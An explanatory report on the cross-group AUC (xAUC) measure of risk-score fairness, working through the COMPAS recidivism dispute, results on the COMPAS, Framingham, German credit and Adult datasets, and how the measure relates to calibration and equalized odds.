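# Kallus and Zhou's Cross-Group AUC (xAUC): Measuring the Fairness of Risk Scores

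## The dispute over COMPAS and the definition of xAUC

The cross-group AUC, or xAUC, measures how accurately a risk score ranks two people from different groups. It is the probability that a person from one group who had the good outcome has a higher score than a person from another group who had the bad outcome. If that probability changes when the groups swap places, the score's ranking mistakes disadvantage one group more than the other. *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (2019), by Nathan Kallus and Angela Zhou, introduced the measure at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Kallus is an associate professor at Cornell Tech and a research director at Netflix, according to Stanford Data Science's profile *Nathan Kallus*. Zhou was a doctoral student at Cornell when the paper came out and is now an assistant professor at the University of Southern California.

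A risk score is a number that a model gives each person to express how likely an outcome is. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives the example of body mass index (weight divided by squared height) as a crude score for the risk of diabetes. A cut-off, say 30, turns the score into a yes-or-no classifier. Most research on algorithmic fairness has studied scores used as classifiers, where the model's output decides whether a defendant stays in jail before trial or an applicant gets a loan.

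People who work with risk scores often use the whole range of scores rather than a single cut-off. Kallus and Zhou point to criminal justice, where one common approach is to match the intensity of social services to a person's risk of reoffending, and to medicine, where clinicians use scores to triage scarce resources. Lenders use predicted default risk to set interest rates as well as to turn people down. Cities send inspectors first to the sites that a model ranks as most likely to fail or to be contaminated. In these uses, an auditor has no single threshold at which to count errors, and what matters is the order in which the scores rank people or sites. Ranking those with one outcome above those with the other is called bipartite ranking.

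### What ProPublica and Northpointe each measured

The best-known dispute over a risk score concerns COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a product of Northpointe, now Equivant. Defendants answer a questionnaire when they enter jail, and the software turns the answers into scores from 1 to 10, with 10 the highest risk. Scores of 1 to 4 are labeled "Low", 5 to 7 "Medium" and 8 to 10 "High".

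In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS of bias against black defendants. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. The reporters used a public records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They kept only the pretrial scores, matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth, and looked for a new arrest within two years, which is what "reoffending" means in the figures here. Their error analysis covered 7,214 people and treated any score above Low as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

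Those predictions were correct at similar rates for black and white defendants (63 and 59 per cent), but the error rates differed greatly. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45 per cent of black defendants had a Medium or High score, compared with 23 per cent of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, 48 per cent of white defendants had a Low score, compared with 28 per cent of black defendants.

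Northpointe answered with a technical report by Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan (2016), who argued that black and white defendants with the same score had about the same risk of reoffending. They also argued that COMPAS distinguished reoffenders from non-reoffenders about as well among black defendants as among white defendants, a property they called "accuracy equity". ProPublica largely agreed on this last point. It had put the score's predictive accuracy at 62.5 per cent for white defendants and 62.3 per cent for black defendants, using a statistic related to the AUC. In a reply to the company, ProPublica granted that this might satisfy the tool's customers, who are mainly judges, but argued that the tool looks different to defendants it wrongly marks as future criminals.

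*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that an error in how ProPublica built its two-year dataset had inflated the recidivism rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. The error affects any figure that depends on how common reoffending is, including the 63 and 59 per cent above. Correcting it barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, so the core of ProPublica's complaint still holds.

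### The terms of the argument

A denotes a person's group, Y the outcome and R the score. Kallus and Zhou generally let Y = 1 stand for the outcome associated with benefit to the person. For COMPAS, Y = 1 means the person does not reoffend, and a higher R means lower predicted risk. ProPublica uses the opposite coding, in which reoffending is the "positive" outcome and a higher score means higher risk. A person who would not have reoffended but is scored as risky is therefore a false positive for ProPublica and a false negative for Kallus and Zhou. From here on, this report uses Kallus and Zhou's coding unless it says otherwise.

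The base rate is the share of a group with Y = 1. By ProPublica's counts, it is 49 per cent for black defendants and 61 per cent for white defendants, but both figures are probably too low because of the data error.

For a threshold θ, the true positive rate is the share of people with Y = 1 who score above θ, and the false positive rate is the share of people with Y = 0 who do. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as θ varies. The area under this curve, the AUC, equals Pr[R₁ > R₀], where R₁ is the score of a randomly drawn person with Y = 1 and R₀ is the score of a randomly drawn person with Y = 0. The AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ordering. Because every comparison involves one person with each outcome, the AUC does not depend on how common the outcomes are. A within-group AUC draws both people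 from the same group, and accuracy equity means that the within-group AUCs are equal.

A score satisfies group calibration if Pr[Y = 1 | R = r, A = a] = r for every score value r and every group a. For example, of the people in each group who score 0.7, 70 per cent have Y = 1. Sufficiency is a weaker condition, which requires only that the share of people with Y = 1 at each score value be the same in every group. *Classification* shows that relabelling the score values turns a sufficient score into a calibrated one.

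Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced equalized odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. A yes-or-no decision satisfies it when the true positive rate and the false positive rate are each the same in every group. The false positive rates ProPublica reported, 45 and 23 per cent, violate it. Hardt and colleagues extended the definition to scores by requiring that R be independent of A given Y. Among people with the same outcome, scores must then have the same distribution in every group, so every threshold yields a decision with equalized odds. This condition on scores is usually called separation. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) still lists separation and sufficiency among the three prominent criteria of algorithmic fairness.

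When base rates differ, no score can have both group calibration and separation unless it predicts perfectly. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that calibration conflicts even with a weaker condition, that people with the same outcome have the same average score in each group, unless base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. In their reading of the COMPAS dispute, ProPublica had shown that average scores for people with the same outcome differed between groups, while the tool's defenders had shown that it was calibrated, and both findings can be true of the same score.

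### Pairs from different groups

That impossibility result concerns calibration and does not cover equal AUCs, so it does not rule out accuracy equity. Accuracy equity also seems well suited to a score meant to rank people, but each group's AUC compares only pairs of people within that group, so it does not measure how the score ranks people from different groups against each other.

ProPublica's counts of black and white defendants give about 9.4 million possible pairs of one defendant who reoffended and one who did not. In 4.8 million of them, both defendants belong to the same group, and the within-group AUCs describe these pairs. The other 4.6 million pair a black defendant with a white one. Northpointe's comparison leaves out this 48 per cent, even though anyone who works down a single list of defendants has both groups on it. Adding a fixed amount to every score in one group leaves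 both within-group AUCs unchanged, because the order inside each group stays the same, but it can completely change the order between the groups.

Kallus and Zhou fill the hole with a curve that mixes the groups. Their cross-ROC curve, or xROC, plots the true positive rate of group a on the vertical axis against the false positive rate of group b on the horizontal, at each threshold θ:

xROC(θ) = ( Pr[R > θ | A = b, Y = 0], Pr[R > θ | A = a, Y = 1] )

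The area under this curve is the xAUC, and like the ordinary AUC it is also a probability:

xAUC(a,b) = Pr[R₁ᵃ > R₀ᵇ]

Here R₁ᵃ is the score of a random person from group a with Y = 1, and R₀ᵇ is the score of a random person from group b with Y = 0. The order of the groups matters because the first one supplies the person with Y = 1. The formula is right, but the sentence that leads up to it in the paper mistakenly names group a twice. When both groups are the same, xAUC(a,a) is the within-group AUC.

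For example, suppose two people in group a have Y = 1 and scores of 0.4 and 0.7, while two people in group b have Y = 0 and scores of 0.3 and 0.6. Pairing each person in a with each person in b gives four pairs. The person at 0.7 scores higher than both people in b, and the person at 0.4 scores higher than only the one at 0.3. The person with Y = 1 has the higher score in three of the four pairs, so xAUC(a,b) = 0.75.

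The general estimate from data does the same counting:

xAUC(a,b) ≈ (1 / (n₁ᵃ · n₀ᵇ)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[R(Xᵢ) > R(Xⱼ)]

The index i runs over the n₁ᵃ people in group a with Y = 1, and j runs over the n₀ᵇ people in group b with Y = 0. X stands for a person's features, and the bracket equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. The sorting routines that compute an ordinary AUC work here unchanged, so nobody has to compare millions of pairs one at a time. Each person appears in many pairs, so the pairs are not independent, and the textbook error formula for a proportion would make the estimate look more precise than it is. DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson solved this problem for the ordinary AUC in 1988, and Kallus and Zhou note that the same method gives confidence intervals for the xAUC in large samples.

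### The gap and its sign

The quantity that bears on fairness is the xAUC gap:

ΔxAUC = xAUC(a,b) − xAUC(b,a)

The xAUC gap is the difference between two misranking rates, Pr[R₁ᵇ ≤ R₀ᵃ] − Pr[R₁ᵃ ≤ R₀ᵇ]. If a high score brings a benefit, a positive gap favours group a. Its deserving members rank above undeserving members of group b more often than happens in reverse, and its undeserving members more often rank level with or above deserving members of group b. A negative gap favours group b. In the hand-worked case, if every pair in the other direction were in the right order, the gap would be 0.75 − 1 = −0.25, to the disadvantage of group a. A gap of zero shows only that the two directions are equally accurate, and random scores also produce one because both xAUCs are 0.5.

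ProPublica's table of errors is enough to show such a gap in COMPAS itself. The label can serve as a score with two values, where Low is the better one and a tie counts as half a correct pair. If a share p of the non-reoffenders and a share q of the reoffenders have the Low label, the chance of ordering a pair correctly is (1 + p − q)/2. ProPublica's counts give four results.

| Person who did not reoffend | Person who reoffended | Share of non-reoffenders with a Low label | Share of reoffenders with a Low label | Chance of correct order |
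|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | 55.2% | 28.0% | 0.636 |
| White | White | 76.5% | 47.7% | 0.644 |
| Black | White | 55.2% | 47.7% | 0.537 |
| White | Black | 76.5% | 28.0% | 0.743 |

The two same-group rows are nearly identical, which is what Northpointe called accuracy equity, but the cross-group rows are far apart. White defendants who reoffended are correctly ranked as riskier than black defendants who did not only slightly more than half the time. Black defendants who reoffended are correctly ranked as riskier than white defendants who did not about three-quarters of the time. With a for black and b for white defendants, the gap is about −0.21. These figures use the same error rates that ProPublica published in 2016, paired across groups instead of within them, and the data error that inflated the recidivism rate barely affects them. Using only two labels erases the difference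 between a score of 1 and a score of 4, but Kallus and Zhou also found a gap of −0.21 with a finer-grained score that they trained on COMPAS data.

The sign of the gap has the opposite meaning when a high score brings harm. In ProPublica's coding, Y = 1 means reoffending and a high score means danger, so xAUC(black, white) is the chance that a black reoffender scores as more dangerous than a white non-reoffender. This is the same comparison as the last row of the table with the coding reversed, so its value is still 0.743. The gap becomes +0.21, although nothing has changed for any defendant. A positive gap now means group a is at a disadvantage, because its non-reoffenders too often score above group b's reoffenders. The sign's meaning depends on what a high score leads to, whether or not the outcome itself is pleasant. In a heart disease score, for example, Y = 1 is an illness, but a positive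 gap still favors group a if high scores bring preventive care.

### The same quantities in toxicity classifiers

In March 2019, five researchers at Jigsaw, a unit of Google, defined the same two cross-group probabilities as Kallus and Zhou for software that detects toxic comments online (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, 2019). They worried that classifiers learn to associate the names of frequently attacked groups, such as "gay" or "muslim", with toxicity, and then give high scores to harmless comments that contain them. In their work, a "subgroup" is the set of comments that mention a given identity, and the "background" is all the rest. Y = 1 means that a comment is toxic.

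Their Background Positive Subgroup Negative AUC (BPSN AUC) is the chance that a toxic comment from the background scores above a harmless comment from the subgroup, or xAUC(background, subgroup) in the notation above. A low value indicates a risk of false positives, where a moderator's threshold catches harmless comments about the group. The Background Negative Subgroup Positive AUC (BNSP AUC) is xAUC(subgroup, background), and a low value indicates a risk that the threshold will miss toxic comments about the group.

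Borkan and colleagues kept the two numbers separate instead of subtracting one from the other, because they wanted to distinguish the two kinds of error. They argued that any single figure for bias is likely to hide something. They also identified a limitation that the xAUC shares. If a classifier slightly raises all of a subgroup's scores, but every toxic comment still scores above every harmless one, both cross-group AUCs remain at 1 and don't reveal the shift. They therefore added the Average Equality Gap, which compares the scores of toxic comments from the subgroup with those of toxic comments from the background, and does the same for harmless comments.

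## What xAUC found in recidivism, income, credit and heart-disease data

Kallus and Zhou trained their own risk scores on four datasets and computed the xAUC for each. Their COMPAS results therefore describe a standard model trained on Broward County's data and are only indirect evidence about Northpointe's 1-to-10 scores.

| Dataset | People | Features | Group a | Group b | Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
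| COMPAS | 6,167 | 402 | Black | White | Did not reoffend within two years |
| Framingham | 4,658 | 7 | Men | Women | Coronary heart disease within ten years |
| German credit | 1,000 | 57 | Under 25 | 25 and over | Did not default |
| Adult | 30,162 | 98 | Black | White | Income above $50,000 |

Y = 1 is good news for the person in every dataset except Framingham, which comes from a heart study.

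For each dataset, Kallus and Zhou trained two models on 70 per cent of the people and tested them on the other 30 per cent, repeating this over 50 random splits. One model was logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. The other was RankBoost, an algorithm trained directly to rank people with Y = 1 above people with Y = 0. They calibrated its scores with Platt scaling, which fits a curve that turns them into probabilities.

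### Gaps in the four datasets

The table below shows the results for logistic regression, with standard errors in parentheses. The last column is calculated from the published figures, and its standard errors treat the two xAUCs as independent, which is reasonable because no test subject counts towards both.

| Dataset | AUC within a | AUC within b | xAUC(a,b) | xAUC(b,a) | xAUC gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
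| COMPAS | 0.737 (0.011) | 0.701 (0.018) | 0.604 (0.023) | 0.813 (0.018) | −0.209 (0.029) |
| Framingham | 0.768 (0.016) | 0.768 (0.014) | 0.795 (0.013) | 0.737 (0.020) | +0.058 (0.024) |
| German credit | 0.726 (0.049) | 0.788 (0.029) | 0.708 (0.048) | 0.802 (0.031) | −0.094 (0.057) |
| Adult | 0.923 (0.007) | 0.898 (0.004) | 0.865 (0.010) | 0.944 (0.004) | −0.079 (0.011) |

On COMPAS, the within-group AUCs suggest that the score works slightly better for black defendants, but the cross-group figures suggest the opposite. White defendants who reoffended rank above black defendants who did not in 60 per cent of pairs, while black defendants who reoffended rank above white defendants who did not in 81 per cent. Ranking errors are thus about twice as common in the first kind of pair. The gap is seven standard errors from zero and the same size as the gap in Northpointe's own Low label, so it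 is unlikely to be a quirk of the new model.

Kallus and Zhou overstate the result when they write that black innocents are "nearly indistinguishable from actually guilty whites". The score separates these two groups badly, but its xAUC of 0.604 is more than four standard errors above the 0.5 that a coin toss would give. That is about a fifth of the way from chance to a perfect ordering, compared with more than three-fifths for the reverse pairing.

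A higher within-group AUC also doesn't necessarily mean that a score is better for that group. *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups* examined two opioid prediction models with a higher AUC among black patients than among white patients, although the difference was statistically significant for only one model. The black patients were a more varied group, and people at very high or very low risk are easy to rank. When the researchers selected white patients who resembled the black patients, the white patients' AUC rose to about the same level. The 0.737 on COMPAS could have a similar cause, but only similar matching would show whether it does.

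The Framingham heart-disease data show most clearly what a within-group comparison misses, because the AUC is the same within each sex. Men who develop heart disease outrank women who do not in 79.5 per cent of pairs, but women who develop it outrank men who do not in only 73.7 per cent. If clinicians gave preventive care to the patients with the highest scores, women who would develop heart disease would lose places to men who would not more often than men who would develop it would lose places to women who would not. The evidence is weaker than for COMPAS, since the gap is only 2.4 standard errors from zero.

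The Adult score's errors are more lopsided than those of COMPAS, although the score is so accurate that its gap can look small. It fails to rank high-income black people above low-income white people in 13.5 per cent of pairs, but fails to rank high-income white people above low-income black people in only 5.6 per cent. Kallus and Zhou suggest that a score like this could lead to high-income black people missing economic opportunities.

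German credit has the second-largest gap and the least certain. The 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.21 to +0.02, so the data are compatible with no gap. The sample is too small to settle the question. In *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021) count 190 borrowers aged 25 or under, of whom 42 per cent were bad risks. A test set of 300 would contain about 57 of these borrowers, about two dozen of them bad risks, and every comparison behind xAUC(b,a) involves one of those bad risks.

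RankBoost produced similar gaps: −0.228 on COMPAS, +0.061 on Framingham, −0.074 on German credit and −0.066 on Adult. Kallus and Zhou take this to suggest that the gaps do not depend on the choice or complexity of the model. Two models trained on the same features are weak evidence for such a general claim, but the results do show that an algorithm built to rank people well overall can still leave a large gap between groups.

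### Who bears the COMPAS gap

The xAUC gap combines two possible problems. A score may place one group's Y = 1 members too low, or it may place the other group's Y = 0 members too high. To tell these apart, Kallus and Zhou define balanced versions of the xAUC, which compare one group's members with everybody who had the opposite outcome:

xAUC¹(a) = Pr[R₁ᵃ > R₀]

xAUC⁰(a) = Pr[R₁ > R₀ᵃ]

R₁ and R₀ without a group letter are scores of people drawn from the whole population. The first measure describes how well the score ranks group a's members with Y = 1, and the second describes how well it ranks those with Y = 0.

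On COMPAS, xAUC¹ is 0.698 for black defendants and 0.781 for white defendants, so black defendants who did not reoffend are less likely than their white counterparts to be ranked as lower risk than a random reoffender. xAUC⁰ is 0.766 for black defendants and 0.641 for white defendants, so white reoffenders are more often ranked as lower risk than a random non-reoffender. The gap is larger for reoffenders (0.125) than for non-reoffenders (0.083), and Kallus and Zhou conclude that the disparity comes mainly from white reoffenders getting undue benefit of the doubt.

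That conclusion is less secure than the gap itself. Some algebra shows that if the two groups were equally large within each outcome, the second difference would exceed the first by exactly the difference between the within-group AUCs. On COMPAS, the within-group AUCs differ by 0.036, which is less than two standard errors. The actual group sizes change this result only slightly. Both differences are still real burdens, and the one for black defendants who did not reoffend is more than four standard errors from zero.

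Adult has the same pattern on a smaller scale, with a difference of 0.031 among high earners and 0.048 among low earners. Kallus and Zhou interpret this as low-income white people being mistaken for high earners, which might get them better loan terms than they should have. They found no clear imbalance of this kind in Framingham or German credit.

### How the overall AUC splits up

A random pair of people with different outcomes must be one of four kinds, depending on the group each person comes from. The overall AUC is therefore a weighted average of two within-group AUCs and two xAUCs. This is Proposition 1 of the paper. Let p be group a's share of the people with Y = 1, and q its share of the people with Y = 0. Then:

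AUC = p·q·xAUC(a,a) + (1−p)·(1−q)·xAUC(b,b) + p·(1−q)·xAUC(a,b) + (1−p)·q·xAUC(b,a)

Kallus and Zhou do not give p and q for COMPAS, but their other figures are enough to calculate them. The balanced value of 0.698 for black non-reoffenders is a weighted average of 0.737 (against black reoffenders) and 0.604 (against white reoffenders), so about 29 per cent of reoffenders must be white. The same calculation gives a white share of about 38 per cent among non-reoffenders. The table below uses these calculated shares.

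| Person who did not reoffend | Person who reoffended | Share of all pairs | Chance of correct order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | 44% | 0.737 |
| White | White | 11% | 0.701 |
| Black | White | 18% | 0.604 |
| White | Black | 27% | 0.813 |

The weighted average is 0.73. Elsewhere in the paper, Kallus and Zhou report an overall AUC of 0.743. They do not explain the small difference, which could come from a different split of the data.

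The average accuracy is 0.73 for both same-race and mixed-race pairs. An auditor who pooled the two directions of mixed-race pairs would conclude that the score ranks people across racial lines as accurately as within them. That is true on average, because the more accurate direction contains more pairs and offsets the less accurate one.

### Errors for individual people

An xAUC of 0.604 could mean that every white reoffender outranks about 40 per cent of the black non-reoffenders. It could also mean that a few white reoffenders outrank almost all of them. To distinguish these cases, Kallus and Zhou compute a conditional xAUC for each person with Y = 0 in group b:

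xAUC(a,b; R₀ᵇ) = Pr[R₁ᵃ > R₀ᵇ | R₀ᵇ]

An individual-level version of xAUC takes one person in group b with Y = 0 and measures the share of group a's members with Y = 1 who score higher. The average of these shares over all such people in group b is the ordinary xAUC, and their spread shows how unevenly the ranking errors are distributed among those people.

On COMPAS, 15 white reoffenders scored below nearly all black non-reoffenders. No errors in the other direction were as extreme. These 15 are about 6 per cent of the roughly 250 white reoffenders a test set would contain, and they account for only a small part of the gap. Dropping them would raise the xAUC from 0.604 to about 0.64, still far below the 0.813 in the other direction. Kallus and Zhou recommend this kind of breakdown for finding the extreme errors that a developer should look at first.

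### Which COMPAS data the paper used

Kallus and Zhou label their COMPAS data as violent recidivism and define Y = 0 as violent reoffending within two years, but their sample of 6,167 people must come from ProPublica's general file, which covers any new arrest. ProPublica also released a smaller file on arrests for violent crimes. After the usual cleaning, Le Quy and colleagues count 6,172 people in the general file and 4,020 in the violent one.

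The COMPAS results almost certainly concern arrests for any crime, and the paper's Brier scores support this. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1), so lower is better. The COMPAS model scored about 0.21 for both groups. In the violent-recidivism file, only about 16 per cent of defendants have a new arrest. Predicting that rate for everybody would give a Brier score of about 0.14, and a trained model would be unlikely to do so much worse.

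The group labels are doubtful too, because the paper may have compared white defendants with all non-white defendants, not just black ones. Le Quy and colleagues count 3,175 black and 2,103 white defendants in the general file, which leaves nearly 900 of the 6,167 people unaccounted for. According to Responsibly, a software package for auditing fairness, 39.1 per cent of these white defendants had a new arrest. White defendants would then be 29 per cent of everyone in the file with a new arrest and 38 per cent of everyone without one, exactly the shares implied by the paper's results. If only black and white defendants were counted, the shares would be 33 and 46 per cent. TIB's *COMPAS Dataset*, a catalogue entry for a 6,167-person version of the data, also codes race as white or non-white.

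So the "black" column in the paper probably covers all non-white defendants, about 78 per cent of whom were black. This changes what the 0.604 describes, but the criticism of the score still holds, because the calculation from Northpointe's Low label compared only black and white defendants and showed the same gap. Race in the Adult dataset may have the same problem, since Le Quy and colleagues note that researchers typically reduce it to white and non-white.

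### What the outcome labels record

In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) surveyed the data used in more than 500 articles on fairness. They found that Adult, COMPAS and German credit were the three most popular datasets, and questioned whether any of them is suitable as a general benchmark.

Kallus and Zhou's main objection to the COMPAS data is that its labels record new arrests, not new offences. Where police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, two people who commit the same crime can get different labels. The paper's "innocents" are people with no recorded new arrest, and some of them may have reoffended without being caught. If there are more such people among white defendants, correcting their labels would change both xAUCs, and the gap between them could grow or shrink depending on these people's scores.

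The German credit dataset covers loans from 1973 to 1975, and only to people the bank had approved. How well a score ranks these borrowers is weak evidence of how well it would rank rejected applicants. The dataset also deliberately includes a high share of bad loans, but this matters less for the xAUC, which does not depend on base rates. Its best-known flaw is that a borrower's sex cannot be recovered from the coding, although many fairness papers have used sex as an attribute. This flaw does not affect Kallus and Zhou's comparison, which is between age groups.

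The Adult dataset comes from a 1994 US survey. Fabris and colleagues see little social use in predicting who earns more than $50,000, and they warn that measures of accuracy and fairness here are very sensitive to that cut-off. The Adult gap of −0.079 therefore applies to that arbitrary cut-off.

Researchers still use the COMPAS data despite these criticisms. *Differential Adjusted Parity for Learning Fair Representations* (2025) acknowledges the heavy criticism of COMPAS but uses it, and *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) includes it as a benchmark.

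Medicine has its own version of the arrest problem, which Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) study with the xAUC in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*. Patients without a test result are commonly labelled as healthy. If doctors test one group less often than another at the same level of risk, more of that group's sick patients get the wrong label. A model trained on those labels may then underestimate the group's risk, and doctors who rely on it may order even fewer tests.

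Chang and colleagues asked when undertesting produces gaps in the within-group AUC and the xAUC. If the groups have the same distribution of features and the same risk for given features, undertesting creates no gap, because the risk model cannot distinguish the groups. If the features are distributed differently, the result depends on which group is undertested. Their mathematical analysis assumes that doctors test patients whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold, plus a few others at random, and that the true outcomes are perfectly predictable. Under these assumptions, undertesting the lower-risk group leaves both gaps at zero, but other patterns of undertesting can create gaps. Simulations supported the theory, and Chang and colleagues also found unequal testing rates in MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records.

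The same problem applies to COMPAS, where the label depends on an arrest instead of a test. An auditor who has only the recorded labels can't tell how much of an xAUC gap comes from the score and how much from the labels.

### Audits since the paper

Researchers have continued to use the xAUC in healthcare. *Responsible AI for Predicting Delayed Hospital Discharge Among Older Adults* checked its models for gaps in the within-group AUC, the xAUC and calibration, since hospitals use such scores to rank patients. In *FairPOT*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) test a way to reduce the xAUC gap, their measure of unfairness, on public and clinical data. Like Chang and colleagues, they report the gap's absolute value, which does not show which group is at a disadvantage.

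Other recent auditing tools still compare only within-group AUCs. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026), which deals with language models, defines its fairness gap as the difference between two groups' AUCs. *KAISEN* (2026), a framework for auditing clinical risk models, reports the largest AUC difference between any two groups, but its formal test is for equalized odds.

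## How the xAUC gap relates to calibration and equalized odds

Kallus and Zhou report that the COMPAS model with the xAUC gap of −0.21 was also well calibrated within each group. A calibrated model can have such a gap because the gap depends on how scores are distributed among people with the same outcome, and calibration doesn't make those distributions equal across groups.

### What moves the gap

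Kallus and Zhou derive a formula for scores that follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) within each combination of group and outcome. Let μ be the mean and σ² the variance, so that μa1 is the mean score of people in group a with Y = 1. The difference between two independent normal variables is also normal, which gives:

xAUC(a,b) = Φ( (μa1 − μb0) / √(σ²a1 + σ²b0) )

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The paper's appendix swaps the two means, but the main text has them in the right order. Scores between 0 and 1 can't be exactly normal, but the xAUC depends only on the order of the scores, so the formula still works if the same rescaling makes both groups' scores normal.

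An invented example, not from Kallus and Zhou, shows how much the xAUCs can differ from the within-group AUCs. All four variances are 0.5, so the denominator is 1. Group a's mean score is 0 for Y = 0 and 0.6 for Y = 1. Group b's score distributions are the same as group a's but shifted up by a fixed amount.

| Group b's means (Y = 0, Y = 1) | AUC within each group | xAUC(a,b) | xAUC(b,a) | xAUC gap |
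|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.6 | 0.726 | 0.726 | 0.726 | 0 |
| 0.3 and 0.9 | 0.726 | 0.618 | 0.816 | −0.198 |
| 0.6 and 1.2 | 0.726 | 0.500 | 0.885 | −0.385 |

In the last row, a random person from group a with Y = 1 has at most a 50% chance of scoring higher than a random person from group b with Y = 0, although the score ranks people equally well within each group.

COMPAS looks much like the middle row. Applying the formula in reverse converts its four published AUCs into distances between means. If the variances are equal, the two cross-group distances should have the same sum as the two within-group distances, and they nearly do (1.15 and 1.16). On the table's scale, white defendants' scores are higher by about 0.26 among non-reoffenders and 0.37 among reoffenders.

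Unequal variances can also produce a gap. Suppose both groups have mean scores of 0 for Y = 0 and 0.6 for Y = 1. Group a's variances are 0.8 for Y = 0 and 0.2 for Y = 1, and group b's are the reverse. The within-group AUCs are still 0.726, but xAUC(a,b) is 0.829 and xAUC(b,a) is 0.682. This is because xAUC(a,b) compares two narrow distributions, which overlap less than the two wide ones in xAUC(b,a).

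### Separation makes the gap zero

Under separation, scores for each outcome have the same distribution in both groups, so the xAUC stays the same when the groups are swapped. Equalized odds at a single threshold doesn't guarantee this, because the groups' error rates can still differ at other thresholds.

Adding and subtracting group b's own AUC shows exactly how the gap depends on error rates:

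ΔxAUC = [xAUC(a,b) − AUCᵇ] + [AUCᵇ − xAUC(b,a)]

The first bracket is group a's true positive rate minus group b's, averaged over thresholds set at the scores of group b's members with Y = 0. The second is group a's false positive rate minus group b's, averaged over thresholds set at the scores of group b's members with Y = 1. Both brackets are zero when separation holds.

On COMPAS, the bracketed terms are −0.097 and −0.112. Averaged over these thresholds, the share of non-reoffenders labeled low risk is about 10 percentage points lower among black defendants than among white defendants, and the share of reoffenders labeled low risk is about 11 points lower. ProPublica reported the same two disparities at one threshold.

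### Calibration does not

Another invented example has 100 people in each group and only two possible scores.

| Group | Score 0.8, Y = 1 | Score 0.8, Y = 0 | Score 0.2, Y = 1 | Score 0.2, Y = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| b | 64 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

The score is perfectly calibrated because, in both groups, Y = 1 for 80 per cent of the people who score 0.8 and 20 per cent of those who score 0.2. But half of group a scores 0.8, compared with 80 per cent of group b. In group a, 80 per cent of people with Y = 1 have the high score, and in group b, 50 per cent of people with Y = 0 have it. With ties counted as half, xAUC(a,b) is (1 + 0.8 − 0.5)/2 = 0.65. In the other direction, 94 per cent of people with Y = 1 in group b and 20 per cent of people with Y = 0 in group a have the high score, so xAUC(b,a) is 0.87.

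If a score is calibrated, the xAUC gap can be calculated from the scores alone. For example, if 80 people score 0.8, then 64 of them have Y = 1, so an auditor can work out how many people at each score have Y = 1 without seeing their outcomes. The gap therefore reflects the level and spread of each group's scores, which depend on the group's base rate and on how much the available features reveal about its members.

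### A zero gap is weaker than separation

The two brackets can also cancel out, so a score can have a zero gap without satisfying separation. In a third invented example, a model predicts group a perfectly, scoring everyone with Y = 1 at 1 and everyone else at 0. Group a's base rate is 0.5. In group b the base rate is 0.3, and everyone scores 0.3. The score is calibrated in both groups. People in group a with Y = 1 outrank everyone in group b, who in turn outrank the people in group a with Y = 0, so both xAUCs are 1. But the score does not distinguish people with Y = 1 from those with Y = 0 within group b, where the AUC is 0.5.

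The example also works with imperfect prediction. If half of group a scored 0.9 and the other half scored 0.1, and those scores were calibrated, both xAUCs would be 0.9.

So the impossibility result for calibration and separation does not extend to calibration and a zero gap. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, restate that result and give a short proof. Let m₁ and m₀ be the average scores of people with Y = 1 and Y = 0. Separation makes these averages the same in both groups. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate p, so p = p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀. Subtracting group b's equation from group a's gives:

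pₐ − p_b = (pₐ − p_b)·(m₁ − m₀)

If the base rates differ, m₁ − m₀ must be 1. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, everyone with Y = 1 must score 1 and everyone with Y = 0 must score 0. A zero xAUC gap doesn't require equal averages. In the example, the average score for people with Y = 1 is 1 in group a and 0.3 in group b.

In their main theorem, Matsui Smola and Smola prove more broadly that whenever two groups' data differ, a model that satisfies any finite set of fairness criteria still violates some other criterion.

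### What remains after equalizing true positive rates

Hardt and colleagues also proposed a weaker condition than equalized odds, equality of opportunity, which requires only equal true positive rates. Kallus and Zhou's Proposition 2 gives the xAUC gap that remains if this condition holds at every threshold.

To meet the condition, they adjust group b's scores so that its members with Y = 1 have the same score distribution as group a's members with Y = 1. The adjustment keeps everyone in group b in the same order, so AUCᵇ does not change. Since group a's members with Y = 1 now have the same scores as group b's, comparing them with group b's members with Y = 0 gives AUCᵇ. By the same reasoning, xAUC(b,a) becomes AUCᵃ. Therefore:

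ΔxAUC after adjustment = AUCᵇ − AUCᵃ

The table applies this formula to the published logistic regression results.

| Dataset | Original xAUC gap | Gap with equal true positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | −0.209 | −0.036 |
| Framingham | +0.058 | 0.000 |
| German credit | −0.094 | +0.062 |
| Adult | −0.079 | −0.025 |

On COMPAS, more than four-fifths of the xAUC gap would disappear. The rest would be the difference in accuracy that Northpointe considered when it defended the score. On German credit, the gap would change sign, although it is not clearly different from zero before or after the change.

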